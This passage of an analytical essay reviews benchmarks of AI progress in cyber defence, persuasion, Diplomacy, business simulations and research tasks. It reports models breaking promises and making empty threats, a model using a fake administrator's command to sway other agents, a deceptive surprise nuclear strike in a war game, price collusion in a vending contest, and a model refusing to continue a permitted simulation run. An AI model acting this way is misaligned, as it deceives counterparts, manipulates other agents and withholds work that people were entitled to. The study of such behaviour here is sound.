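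The conversion still helps show how much a penalty of a given size would matter. Even a defender who cut attackers' success rate from 90% to 50% might set them back by little more than a year if nobody improved the defence.

### The missing series of successive models

Measuring the growth rate requires running several generations of attackers against the same defender. The Alias Robotics group's two studies of defended networks used only Opus 4.6 as the attacker. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues compared two generations, but on an undefended training network, where Opus 4.5 captured at most 8 of 27 flags and Opus 4.6 captured 14. Technical failures ended eight of the ten Opus 4.5 runs early, so the difference in scores may not be due to the models alone.

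Researchers also can't simply repeat the 2025 attack-and-defence contests with newer models, because Hack The Box, the company that hosted them, has discontinued the platform.

An AI model can evidently be much better at attack than defence, or vice versa, so a new generation of models won't necessarily improve both equally. In tests on MHBench by Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, alias2-mini defended as well as Opus 4.6 but captured none of the 164 flags when attacking, while Opus 4.6 captured 67. These results give some reason to doubt the researchers' suggestion that contests between AI models will remain useful tests because gains in attack are matched by equivalent gains in defence. Matched gains would keep the attackers' success rate flat.

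*COHORT* (Frydman, Zilberman and colleagues, 2026) held the attacker constant by replaying the same scripted attack before and after each of 1,782 attempts to improve a network's defences. In 46.7% of attempts, the change disrupted the attack while keeping the network connected. The researchers excluded adaptive attackers so they could attribute the difference to the defence. The study therefore can't show what happens when the attacker looks for a way around the new defence.

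To measure how fast AI attackers improve, researchers would keep the defending model, its instructions and its network constant, and use each new model release as the attacker. Repeating the series with defenders of several strengths, as in *ZERO-APT*, would show whether the rate of improvement depends on the defender.

No group appears to have published a series of results for successive models against an active defender. The closest equivalent, AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, compares seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 on the same two cyber ranges, which have no defender. AISI's much harder range, Zero Energy, had automated protection, but no person or AI responded to the attack.

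AISI has said since its first tests of Mythos Preview that it cannot be sure how the model would do against well-defended systems. In May 2026 it announced plans to add active defences to its evaluations, but in July its ranges still lacked them. AISI could provide the first real estimate of how quickly models improve at hacking against active opposition by running successive models against the same defender.

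## Negotiation, persuasion and Diplomacy

In a negotiation, a counterpart can bluff, break a promise or walk away, and a model may not get feedback on its judgment of them until much later. Language models have an advantage because negotiation is conducted in words, and they write fluent, well-informed text faster than any person. They are already better than experts at changing a stranger's mind in one short conversation. It is much less clear how they compare with people in longer dealings, or how fast they are improving.

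### Persuading a stranger in 14 minutes

*AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) reports four experiments run between October 2025 and May 2026, with 6,923 participants and 18,978 text conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal, such as keeping the monarchy, on a scale from 0 to 100. They then discussed it with a person or an AI model, without knowing which, and rated their agreement again. The median conversation lasted 14 minutes.

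The AI persuaders were Claude Opus 4.1 and 4.6, ChatGPT-4o, GPT-5.4, Grok 4.20 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The table shows how far each group moved opinions, compared with a chat about a non-political topic:

| Persuaders | Preparation | Average shift |
|---|---|---|
| 132 random members of the public | None | 4.7 points |
| 19 professional canvassers | A week's notice of the topics | 6.9 points |
| 87 top performers in a persuasion tournament | 3 hours of practice | 7.2 points |
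| 56 elite debaters | 8 hours of paid research, 1.5 hours of practice | 8.3 points |
| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | 16 hours of paid preparation, 7 hours of practice | 9.7 points |
| AI models | Instructions to argue with facts | About 13 points |

All the debaters had reached at least the semifinals of a major international tournament, and four were world champions. They chose the topics and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The coaching let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. Yet none of the 275 people in the first two experiments had an estimated effect above the AI average.

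In the fourth experiment, participants talked to Claude Opus 4.6 or to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for Save the Children for years, then decided how much of a £1 bonus to give to the charity. The median conversation lasted ten minutes. The model raised donations by 17.2 pence compared with the control group, nearly three times the canvassers' 6.4 pence. The ratio is uncertain because the canvassers' 95% confidence interval starts at zero, but the 10.8-pence difference is well established, with an interval from 6.4 to 15.1 pence.

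Much of the models' advantage came from how fast they write. They averaged 294 words per reply and answered almost instantly, whereas the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the models to human speed and length, their lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Under these limits, the models made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37.

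The experiment's rules may have widened the gap, because human persuaders couldn't paste in prepared text or type while waiting for a reply. Speed should matter less in a negotiation where each side has several days to answer, although a model could use those days for research.

Although the participants could disagree, they also lost nothing by changing their minds, and nobody argued the other side in the same conversation. The experiments therefore show that models can adapt their arguments to a person, but not that they can beat an opponent who wants them to fail.

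They also provide little evidence about growth. Hackenburg and colleagues note that early AI systems couldn't match professional debaters, and that more recent ones had begun to match or surpass ordinary online participants. This is clear progress, but it isn't enough to calculate a doubling time.

### Meta's Cicero

In the board game Diplomacy, seven players each control a European power and compete to capture territories called supply centres. Before each set of moves they negotiate, often in private, and then everyone moves at the same time. An army can rarely advance without another army's support, so players need allies, but no agreement is binding. A player may promise to support a neighbour's attack and then invade the neighbour instead.

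Meta's Cicero, from 2022, was the first prominent AI system to play the full game of Diplomacy with people at a human level. It combined a fairly small language model with a separate planning algorithm, and Meta trained it on records of human games. Like Deep Blue, it was a specialised system rather than a general language model.

Cicero was much better at tactics than at communicating with other players. *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (Wongkamjan, Gu et al., 2024) reports on about two dozen games between Cicero and people, totaling more than 200 player-hours. Cicero consistently outplayed the humans but struggled with deception and persuasion. Meta's Diplodocus, built for a version of Diplomacy without messages, was also tactically inventive. Markus Zijlstra, an expert player quoted in *AI Finds A Way* (2026), describes it playing Germany mainly with fleets, although Germany usually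 relies on armies.

A player can therefore win at Diplomacy without negotiating well. To measure negotiation separately, researchers need to compare the same players' results with and without messages.

### General language models at Diplomacy

In March 2025, most general models could not finish even a minimal single-player version of Diplomacy. Of the models *SPIN-Bench* (2025) tested, only o1-preview, o1 and GPT-4o finished the game.

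Five months later, *Democratizing Diplomacy* (Duffy, Paech and colleagues, 2025) reported that much smaller models could complete full seven-player games. Much of that change probably came from the harness, which described the board in text, calculated routes to nearby targets and listed every legal move.

Duffy and colleagues tested every model against the same opponents. Each model played France in 20 games, up to the game year 1925, while six copies of Devstral-Small, a small open model, played the other powers. The score adds up the years France survived, the supply centres it held and a bonus for winning early. France gets about 25 points just for surviving to the end.

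OpenAI's o3 came first with 41.2 points, and Google's small gemma-3-12b came last of 12 models with 29.4. The benchmark clearly separates strong models from weak ones, but nearly all of these models were available at the same time. The closest comparison between generations is Meta's Llama 3.3 against the larger Llama 4 Maverick. They scored 38.1 and 39.0, a difference smaller than the margin of error.

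Repeating the benchmark with later models would give a useful series of scores, and there is still room for improvement. A win in 1910 with 18 supply centres would score about 58 points.

CodeSOTA's *Diplomacy Arena* includes newer models and shows almost no progress, with Gemini 3 Pro at 60%, o3 at 58% and Claude Opus 4.5 at 57%. However, it compiles the best public result for each model, and the test conditions may differ, so these scores aren't evidence that progress has stalled. They are a reason to compare the models under the same conditions.

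Prompts can matter as much as the choice of model. Instructions to play more aggressively raised Devstral-Small's record as France from three wins in ten games to nine. On METR's curve with a slope β of 0.6, that gain corresponds to 5.1 doublings of the time horizon, or about 20 months at one doubling every four months. The samples are small, and success in a single setting can jump without a large gain in general ability, but a comparison between model generations would need equally good prompts for both. Every's *To Improve LLMs Coach Them Like Athletes in an Arena*, an account of the same project, describes a similar change in GPT-5, which was easy to exploit until its prompt told it to be more aggressive.

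Duffy and colleagues also compared o3 with Kimi K2, a Chinese open model, with and without negotiation. o3 led by 3.1 points without messages but by only 0.65 points with them, a lead that was not statistically significant. They suggest that o3 became reluctant to take territory from its allies, which may have reduced its tactical advantage.

According to an AI judge, the models broke between 35% (Gemini 2.5 Flash) and 51% (Kimi K2) of their promises. Some of these were probably mistakes rather than betrayals. The models broke 66–76% of their promises to support another player's units, but they also had trouble writing support orders correctly, and the judge counted a failure to act as a broken promise.

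Some tactics that worked on these opponents would not work on people. In one experiment, the persuading model could include a fake administrator's command in its messages, which changed the other players' attitudes far more than any honest argument did. Like the attacks on KataGo, this trick exploited a weakness of one kind of opponent. No people played in the benchmark, so the results do not show how general models would do against human negotiators.

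In *Age of LLM* (2026), a two-player war game with hidden information and free messages, 28% of the messages that losing models sent near the end of a match contained threats they could not carry out. GPT-5.5 was undefeated, but it played only seven matches, too few to say much about its advantage.

### Keeping track of the opponent and the clock

Simpler games can test whether a model takes account of how much time is left. In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) ran seven tournaments of the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which two players choose each round whether to cooperate or defect. They get 3 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets nothing.

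Defecting always earns more in a single round, but it can provoke retaliation later. Consider an opponent called Grim Trigger, which cooperates until the other player defects once and then defects for the rest of the match. If the match continues after each round with probability δ, the expected totals are

always cooperate: 3 / (1 − δ)

always defect: 5 + δ / (1 − δ)

Cooperation earns more when δ is above one half, so a player should cooperate if the chance of the match ending after each round is below 50%. The next table gives the two totals, ignoring the tournaments' 30-round limit, and how often two of the models cooperated across all their opponents:

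| Chance of ending after each round | Always cooperate | Always defect | Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated | GPT-4o mini cooperated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 30 points | 14 points | 85% | 88% |
| 25% | 12 points | 8 points | 77% | 87% |
| 75% | 4 points | 5.3 points | 2% | 96% |

Gemini cooperated less when matches were likely to be shorter, which is the better strategy in theory, while GPT-4o mini cooperated more, even though cooperation was no longer advantageous. Payne and Alloui-Cros gave successful players more copies in each new phase, and GPT-4o mini had none left by the third phase of the 75% tournament.

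They also report that the models' written explanations often discuss the opponent's likely strategy and the time remaining. The evidence is limited because they ran each condition only once and told the models the chance that the game would end. The models were also small and are now old, so GPT-4o mini's failure is weak evidence about what current models can do.

The tournaments offer a rare comparison between model generations. In matches with a 10% chance of ending after each round, Gemini 2.5 Flash averaged 37.7 points against an opponent that repeats its move after a good result and changes it after a bad one, up from 29.3 for the older Gemini 1.5 Flash. But the newer model scored lower against Grim Trigger, averaging 21.9 points to the older model's 24.6. Random variation in match length could explain some of this, but the newer model still defected often enough to set off permanent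 punishment. Gains against a forgiving opponent therefore may not carry over to an unforgiving one.

In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Payne tested more capable models in a simulated nuclear crisis. Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash played 21 games as the leaders of rival powers. Each turn, each model predicted its opponent's next action, announced its own intention and then chose an action that could differ from the announcement.

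A deadline reversed the results of games between different models. Claude won all six of its games without a deadline but only two of six with one. GPT-5.2 lost all four without a deadline and won six of eight with one. In one of those wins, GPT-5.2 held back for 18 turns, then launched a large nuclear attack on the 19th, just before the deadline. Its opponent, Gemini, had predicted a conventional attack, citing GPT-5.2's record of restraint.

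Payne thinks GPT-5.2 exploited its reputation for restraint, though it may have abandoned restraint only because it was close to defeat. The games with deadlines also used different crisis scenarios, so the deadline may not explain the whole reversal. The games show that models can reason about an opponent when prompted, but the harness required a forecast every turn, so we can't tell whether they would do so unprompted.

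### From minutes to months

None of these studies estimates a time horizon. Payne and Alloui-Cros varied the average match length from about 1.3 rounds to about ten, but a longer match also changes which strategy is best, and they had no data on how long humans take to play. Hackenburg and colleagues let participants end a conversation after the second turn, so its length partly depended on how well it was going.

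Their data on preparation come closest to what a horizon requires. A horizon could be measured as the preparation time people would need to match the AI, like the thinking time a grandmaster would need to match a chess engine. Between the debaters' two attempts, their paid preparation doubled from 8 to 16 hours and their effect on opinions rose by an estimated 1.0 point, but they were still 4.1 points behind the AI. If each further doubling added another point, they would need 4.1 more doublings to match it, or about 270 hours of preparation in total.

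The true figure could be very different, because the 95% confidence interval for the improvement runs from a loss of 0.5 points to a gain of 2.5. At the upper end, about 50 hours of preparation would close the gap, while at the lower end no amount would. The second eight hours were also spent on coaching, which may help more or less than further research. We can't estimate a growth rate from only two preparation times and no series of successive models.

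Lasting influence is even harder to infer from a short conversation. In September 2026, about 5 to 10 months after most of the conversations, Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed the participants again. They found that the changes in opinion had shrunk substantially, whether a person or an AI had caused them, and detected no effect on new donations.

Hackenburg and colleagues also caution that a model that is more persuasive than a stranger may not be more persuasive than someone the audience already knows and trusts. Months of dealing with the same counterpart would give both sides time to build or lose such trust. A model that breaks a third of its promises in Diplomacy starts the next game with a clean record, but a supplier would remember broken promises when deciding whether to renew a contract.

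## Running a simulated company against competitors

A business simulation can combine an adapting opponent with delayed feedback, and an experimenter can vary each separately. Chen, Narasimhan and Liu (2026) tried this in *CEO-BENCH*, where an AI agent runs a fictional software company for 500 simulated days.

### The company and its decisions

The company, NovaMind, sells subscriptions. It starts with no customers and $1 million, and its score is the cash it has on the last day. If its cash falls below zero, it goes bankrupt and the run ends.

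The agent can take any number of actions in each simulated week by writing Python code that calls 34 tools. It sets prices, usage limits and discounts, buys advertising, and pays for product development, computing capacity and customer support. It also negotiates contracts with large customers. The market has 26 groups of customers with different budgets and standards, and the agent can discover some of these groups only by paying for market research.

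The agent has roughly the information a real manager would have. It can search 19 database tables of records such as orders, payments and support tickets, and read a simulated social media feed. It is not shown how satisfied customers are, how much they would pay or when the competitor will act, so it has to infer these from sales, complaints and cancellations.

Most costs are immediate, but most benefits take weeks to arrive. Subscribers decide whether to stay when their next bill is due, research projects finish after an uncertain delay, and even market research may be slightly out of date when it arrives. Satisfaction is a running average of a customer's recent experience, so poor service may not cause cancellations until later. Those cancellations damage the company's reputation, which reduces the number of new customers.

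In the best run by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, cash fell to about $626,000 by day 30 but reached $12.6 million by the end, so an agent that judged the strategy by its first month would have abandoned it.

### How the competitor behaves

The competitor acts by occasionally launching an improvement, which makes every customer expect a better product for the same price. Launches are rarer early in the run and tend to get bigger later.

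Part of this pressure is random, and part depends on what the agent has done. Let S be the random size of a launch and H the general product improvement that NovaMind has built up and the competitor has not yet matched. Customers' expectations then rise by

B = max(S, uH)

where u is a random fraction between 0.2 and 0.5. Suppose NovaMind is 10 quality points ahead, S is 2 and u is 0.3. The competitor copies 3 points, expectations rise by 3, and 7 points are left for it to copy later. If S had been 4, expectations would have risen by 4 instead, because that is more than the 3 points available to copy.

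When an improvement is aimed at a single customer group, the competitor copies it separately and more slowly. An agent can therefore keep more of its lead by specialising, which is a real strategic choice.

The competitor adapts only in this narrow way. It has no cash or prices of its own in Chen and colleagues' equations, so it cannot start a price war, and it does not search for the agent's weaknesses. It follows the same rule against every model, so its strength stays constant, which is necessary for measuring growth. However, because the rule copies a fixed range of fractions, it makes the penalty proportional to the lead by assumption. The simulation therefore can't show whether real competitors would take a growing share of the lead as models improve.

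### Profits, bankruptcies and a fixed set of rules

Chen and colleagues ran each model three times. The table gives their detailed results for ten models and for a simple program that follows fixed rules:

| Model | Bankruptcies in three runs | Best result |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 | $27.8 million |
| GPT-5.5 | 2 | $21.3 million |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0 | $390,000 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 1 | $98,000 |
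| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2 | $70,000 |
| GLM 5.1 | 3 | Bankrupt on day 324 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3 | Bankrupt on day 231 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 3 | Bankrupt on day 226 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 3 | Bankrupt on day 176 |
| Grok 4.20 | 3 | Bankrupt on day 37 |
| Fixed rules | None in the run reported | $15.8 million |

Only Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 made a profit, and GPT-5.5 went bankrupt in two of its three runs. All the runs used the same random seed, so the large differences between GPT-5.5's results probably came more from its own choices than from market luck.

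Another set of results, which includes newer models, is less favourable. Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 4.8 ended their best runs with more than $1 million, but none matched the fixed rules, so Opus 4.8's best result is at least $12 million lower in this set than in the table. Either the simulator changed or three runs are too few to give a stable best score. In both cases, combining the two sets into one trend would be a mistake.

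Refusals also complicate Fable 5's score. Chen and colleagues reported on the *CEO-Bench* project page (June 2026) that one of Fable 5's three runs stopped because the model refused to continue. In the other two, Opus 4.8 sometimes handled requests that Fable 5 refused. Even so, Fable 5 was the only model at that point to make a profit in more than one run.

The fixed rules set prices once, served a single customer group, spent fixed amounts on development and advertising, and adjusted computing capacity to recent use. They were simple, but they had two advantages over the models. They always advertised through the best channel for their customers, which the models had to discover. Chen and colleagues also chose them as the best of 24 versions tested in the same simulated market, whereas the models had no practice runs.

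Most models put less than 20% of their advertising spending into the best channel for each group, which is worse than choosing at random among the five channels. This is a failure to learn from data and has little to do with the competitor.

The fixed rules also didn't depend on what the competitor did, and they still made almost $15 million even though it was active throughout. CEO-Bench therefore tests whether an agent can run a sound business under competitive pressure more than whether it can outwit a rival. Final cash is also an imperfect measure of how sound the business is. In its $27.8 million run, Opus 4.8 cut its spending, lost all its customers around the middle of the simulation and kept the cash it had already made.

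Chen and colleagues estimate that a perfect player could finish with about $2.2 billion, or 79 times Opus 4.8's best result. They describe this as a loose guide to the room for improvement. It is probably far too high, because it relies on a plan in which the company starts research projects costing a total of $9.2 million on the first day, when it has $1 million.

### Removing the competitor

To test how much the competitor matters, Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6 run NovaMind against four weaker versions of the competitor, and also with no competitor. Three of the weaker versions copied 10%, 20% and 30% of NovaMind's unmatched improvements. The fourth copied nothing and made only its preset launches.

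The task was generally easier with a weaker competitor and much easier with none. Competition therefore explains part of the poor results, at least for Sonnet 4.6. It is unknown whether competition matters as much for stronger models. Sonnet 4.6 went bankrupt in two of its three ordinary runs and barely survived the third, so a modest drop in difficulty could have greatly improved its results.

It is also unclear how much of the effect comes from the competitor's adaptation. Removing the competitor stops all of its launches, including those that would have happened regardless of what the agent did. The same problem affects the comparisons of defended and undefended networks, because a defender both strengthens the network in advance and responds to the attack.

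The version with only preset launches comes closer to isolating adaptation, but a competitor that never copies is also weaker on average. A better control would be to record every rise in expectations during a run against the adaptive competitor, then replay the same rises on the same days in a new run. The agent would face equal pressure overall, but from a competitor that did not respond to its choices. Any difference in the results would be due to adaptation.

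### Shortening the simulation to 50 days

Chen and colleagues also ran a 50-day version of the simulation, a tenth of the original length, and told the models to maximise their cash. Every model they evaluated finished with less than the $1 million it started with, so the length of the simulation alone doesn't explain the poor results.

Length may still have an effect. The shorter run removes most of the decisions, but research projects and customer payments take just as long, so investments have less time to pay off. On day 30 of Fable 5's best 500-day run, its cash was more than a third below the starting amount. Even a good manager might show a loss after 50 days. Chen and colleagues tested the fixed rules only over 500 days, so there is no 50-day baseline to compare the models with.

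To test the effect of delayed feedback, researchers could keep the simulation at 500 days and shorten the delays, for instance by having customers pay every week and research projects finish immediately. If scores rose sharply, slow feedback would be a large part of the problem.

The competitor probably had little effect on the 50-day runs, because it becomes active only after a certain day and its early launches are less frequent. The models' losses in those runs more likely came from hidden information, start-up costs and bad decisions. The two experiments suggest that the competitor matters over 500 days, but that the models would struggle to start a profitable company quickly even without one.

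Neither experiment shows whether the competitor's effect increases with the length of the contest. Such an increase would make time horizons grow more slowly on adversarial tasks, not just start lower. Testing for it would require running both the 50-day and 500-day simulations with and without the competitor. If removing the competitor helped much more over 500 days, after allowing for its late start, that would mean its effect increases with length.

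### What the harness contributes

CEO-Bench's scores depend heavily on the harness. In the main experiments, the agent used a simple harness that let it run commands and read and edit files. Chen and colleagues also ran Fable 5 in Claude Code and GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, which are Anthropic's and OpenAI's own coding harnesses. Both models did worse in these harnesses and took far fewer turns per simulated day.

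Chen and colleagues suspect that the coding harnesses' built-in instructions, which are written for software engineering, caused the difference. They can't confirm this because they don't have the full details of either product. A manager who stops looking once the simple tasks are done, as a programmer can when the code works, may miss a fall in satisfaction or a new product from the competitor.

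This is a good reason for caution when comparing domains. If researchers test a model on software and business tasks with the same coding harness, some of the gap in scores will come from the harness but may look like a weakness in strategy. Growth rates could also mislead, because developers have put a lot of work into coding harnesses. Software scores may have risen because both harnesses and models improved, while business scores have not benefited from harness improvements in the same way.

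The simple harness has limitations too, because it clears the agent's history at the start of each simulated week and leaves only the instructions and a memory file that the agent writes. An agent that doesn't record why it raised a price may reverse the decision a month later. Some apparent failures of strategy in CEO-Bench could therefore result from poor note-taking.

### Vending machines and football clubs

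Andon Labs, an AI safety testing company, has the longest-running series of business simulations. In its original Vending-Bench, an agent ran a virtual vending machine. The Decoder's *As a virtual vending machine manager, AI swings from business smarts to paranoia* reports that models sometimes outperformed humans and sometimes spiralled into conspiracy theories. Andon Labs attributed the failures to a lack of long-term coherence.

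The second version of Vending-Bench lasts a full simulated year, includes adversarial suppliers and averages each model's score over five runs (Epoch AI, *Vending-Bench 2*). Chen and colleagues report that Fable 5 turned $500 into about $5,700 on it, with fairly steady growth after some early ups and downs. This 11-fold gain is close to the 13-fold gain in its best CEO-Bench run, but the growth was much smoother. Once an agent has found good suppliers and products in Vending-Bench 2, it can keep restocking and selling.

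Chen and colleagues also criticise the original Vending-Bench and its successor for using a language model to play the suppliers, which may reward promises that no real business would believe. A high score would then partly reflect skill at exploiting gullible suppliers, as with the fake administrator's commands in Diplomacy.

In a competitive version from August 2026, Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 ran rival vending machines for a simulated year and could email each other under pseudonyms. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that the models began coordinating prices after learning that they would compete on a busy San Francisco street. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price but soon sold below it. Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182.

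That balance is nearly twice what Fable 5 earned in the ordinary version, but the two results come from different conditions, so they don't show that Opus 5 is better at business or that competition is harmless. Collusion also makes the balance harder to interpret, because rivals who agree on high prices can all earn more than rivals who compete. A high balance is therefore less clear evidence of beating an opponent than a win in chess, where one side's gain is the other's loss.

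*FM-Bench* (2026) offers a more systematic comparison, based on football management. A model manages a club for 20 simulated years and must make decisions at 340 to 400 points. Players' true ability is never revealed, some investments take a long time to pay off, and the board can fire the manager. In the solo version, each model plays in a fixed, scripted world. In the Arena version, which runs on the same engine, 15 leading models manage competing clubs.

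Together, the two versions could do for 15 models what Chen and colleagues' experiment did for one. A model that does well alone but badly in the Arena presumably has trouble with opponents rather than with running a club. The solo version is better for measuring progress over time because the Arena's difficulty changes with its participants. The Arena is better for measuring how capable rivals affect a model's results.

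*FM-Bench* also found that models had hundreds of transfer bids rejected without ever learning the players' true prices. The stronger models did plan ahead well, reducing slow-paying investments before the end of the simulation and renewing contracts before the deadline. Planning for delayed results and learning from an opponent's refusals may therefore improve at different rates.

### Cash balances and human time

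Newer models generally do better at CEO-Bench, but the gains are uneven. Among Anthropic's models in the detailed table, the best result rises from bankruptcy for Haiku 4.5 to $70,000 for Sonnet 4.6, $390,000 for Opus 4.7 and $27.8 million for Opus 4.8. Haiku and Sonnet are smaller models than Opus, so only the last step compares successive versions of the same product. The result increased 71-fold between those two versions, far more than software horizons could plausibly have changed.

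Compounding makes the jump look larger than it is. Ending with $27.8 million after 500 days is equivalent to average growth of 4.8% a week, and ending with $390,000 is equivalent to an average loss of 1.3% a week. Another percentage point of weekly growth would have roughly doubled Opus 4.8's final cash. Small improvements in management greatly change the score once a company is past breaking even, but below that point even large improvements may only postpone bankruptcy.

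A doubling of cash therefore can't be treated as a doubling of the time horizon. The competitive simulations don't give a growth rate either, because the August vending contest compared three models at a single time, and *FM-Bench*'s Arena changes whenever its participants change. The existing scores are compatible with business ability growing as fast as software ability or much more slowly.

The number of simulated days can't substitute for human working time either. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, point out that a Vending-Bench run can exceed 20 million tokens even though its decisions are simple. They also note that repeated failures can turn a task of twenty operations into one of eighty, so a run may be long because the agent made errors. Time horizons avoid both problems by using the time a person would need, but Chen and colleagues report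 no results for people. CEO-Bench can therefore be used to rank models and track their improvement, but not to measure their ability in human working time.

Researchers could get the missing measurement by having skilled managers play the same simulation at different speeds. At one hour per simulated week, a complete run would take about 71 hours. The researchers could then find how much working time managers need to match a model's typical final cash. Repeating this for successive models, with and without the competitor, would give two growth rates in the same units as the software trend.

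## Research work with slow or unclear feedback

Research usually involves slow feedback but no competitor, unlike running a company in CEO-Bench. If models do much worse at research than at ordinary programming, competition can't be the reason.

It could take two years to see whether a model chose the right research direction, so evaluators usually substitute an expert's opinion, which takes days. Such tests are more informative about how models do when they can't check their own work than about whether they can wait for a result and learn from it.

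### METR's November tasks

In their November 2026 update, Kinniment and colleagues extended METR's measurements to longer tasks and tasks that need more judgment. Growth remained fast on the longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report in The Information that models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that their time horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

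Both figures depend on estimates of how long the new tasks would take people. Errors in those estimates affect the newest models most, because older models fail the long tasks anyway. If the estimates for the longest tasks were twice the true times, the newest models' estimated horizons would be twice their true length. Over two years, a true doubling time of 4.2 months would then look like 3.6 months.

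Changing the tasks has already had effects of this size. When METR (2026) revised its task suite in January, GPT-5's horizon rose from 138 to 214 minutes, and the horizon of one GPT-4 version fell from 8.5 to 3.6 minutes. The ratio between the two horizons grew from 16 to 59.

In one of the judgment tasks, models had to design new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's researchers scored the designs. This is a good example of unclear feedback, because the designer of an evaluation has no pass-or-fail tests, like those for a program, to show whether it measures anything useful.

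Accounts of the result differ. Newsroom America reports that METR's employees found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. It also reports that METR describes newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 as "borderline above the bar" on these tasks, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year ago. Faisal writes that no model cleared the bar on judgment-heavy work.

The first two statements are compatible if a design can meet METR's minimum standard without being good enough to use. Faisal's statement is harder to reconcile with them unless he counts a borderline result as a failure. On any reading, current models are near METR's standard and have improved over the past year. That isn't enough to estimate a growth rate, because the distance between "clearly below" and "borderline above" has no unit.

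Finding no useful designs among a hundred would be much worse than finding none among ten, so the number of designs the models produced also matters. A comparison with humans matters too, since experienced researchers also have ideas for evaluations that their colleagues wouldn't use.

In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than humans. METR may have used the same task earlier, in September. Its pre-release evaluation of Opus 5.5 lists a dataset of rated conceptual arguments among its five tests (METR, 2026).

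Philosophical arguments have no answer key, so a test has to compare the model's scores with somebody's ratings. If those ratings come from humans, people may have an advantage because they share the raters' intuitions, including any mistaken ones. The result still contrasts with the persuasion experiments, where models changed people's minds more than elite debaters did. Models may be better at writing convincing arguments than at judging whether an argument is good.

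Matt Putz, a contributor to the update, expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish, according to Newsroom America. One difficulty is that people may disagree about whether a task was done well, as noted in the newsletter Understanding AI.

### The same code with a stricter judge

An earlier METR study comes closer to isolating the effect of unclear success criteria, because it compares two ways of scoring the same work. According to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*, Parker Whitfill and three colleagues asked four experienced developers, who maintain three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified, to review 296 code contributions by AI models. The benchmark's automated tests had already scored the same contributions.

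The maintainers, who didn't know whether a person or a model had written the code, would have rejected about half of the contributions that passed the tests. They also turned down 32% of human solutions that the projects had adopted. Even after the models' results were scaled to allow for these rejections of human work, their success rates were about 24 percentage points lower when judged by the maintainers than by the tests.

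Claude Sonnet 4.5's 50% horizon was about 50 minutes when success meant passing the tests and 8 minutes when it meant the maintainers' approval, which is 2.6 doublings shorter. The code was identical in both cases, so neither the harness nor the token budget can explain the difference. The maintainers rejected some of the code for poor style, but they rejected many submissions because the code did not fix the problem.

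The study also suggests that growth may be slower when maintainers judge the code. The models' success rate rose by 9.6 percentage points a year less under maintainer review than under the tests. Near the middle of METR's curve, with a slope β of 0.6, one doubling of the horizon raises success by about 15 points, so the gap is about 0.6 doublings a year. If horizons on tested code doubled every 131 days, those on reviewed code would double about every 170 days.

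That would be a modest slowdown, and the evidence for it is weak. Whitfill and colleagues describe the trend as less statistically certain than the gap in level. They compared only five models, and GPT-5, one of the newest, did significantly worse than Anthropic's models in the reviews. With so few models, that one result could account for much of the apparent slowdown.

### When each experiment is expensive

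Feedback can also be clear but expensive. The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest in which volunteers try to train a language model as quickly as possible. They can test an idea by timing the training, but every trial uses costly hardware, and small gains are easy to confuse with random variation between runs. Since May 2024, contributors have reduced the training time from about 45 minutes to under two, in 82 steps.

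METR used the contest to measure what it calls an expenditure horizon. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes this as the budget at which a person and an AI agent achieve the same improvement. The agent achieves more than the person below that budget and less above it.

METR estimated that people need about 16 hours for each 1% gain in speed, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour. It based this figure, which it calls very uncertain, on interviews with two leading contributors and an AI model's estimates. The contributors had spent most of their time on ideas that failed.

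Six models then started from a record set in March 2026 and could spend up to $10,000 per run. Their expenditure horizons ranged from zero to $3,300. The apparent gains of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 turned out to be noise. GPT-5.5 made a real gain of about 1%, and Claude Opus 4.8 made one of about 1.5%. At METR's estimated rate, people would gain about 4% for $10,000.

Newer models are therefore improving at this kind of work, but we can't calculate a doubling time because their predecessors achieved nothing. The models' weakness at larger budgets doesn't imply slower growth, because any model with a finite horizon does worse as tasks get bigger, on software as well as on research. METR would have to measure expenditure horizons for several more generations of models to detect slower growth.

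### OpenAI's record of its own research

OpenAI has the largest published record of how AI agents do on real research work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) appeared in September and covers January to July. OpenAI's second *Research acceleration* report (2026), from November, compares March with October:

| Estimated human time | Success in March | Success in October |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
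| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

These tasks are whatever OpenAI's research staff, including managers and infrastructure engineers, asked coding agents to do, and were not designed as a test. In the September report, OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether the agent had succeeded and measured task length by the estimated time a person would need. OpenAI left out sessions whose outcome was uncertain.

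That exclusion matters a lot for slow feedback, because the classifier can't find an outcome when an agent suggests a training method whose value will only become clear after months of experiments. The figures therefore describe research tasks with fairly prompt results, and success on the rest could be lower.

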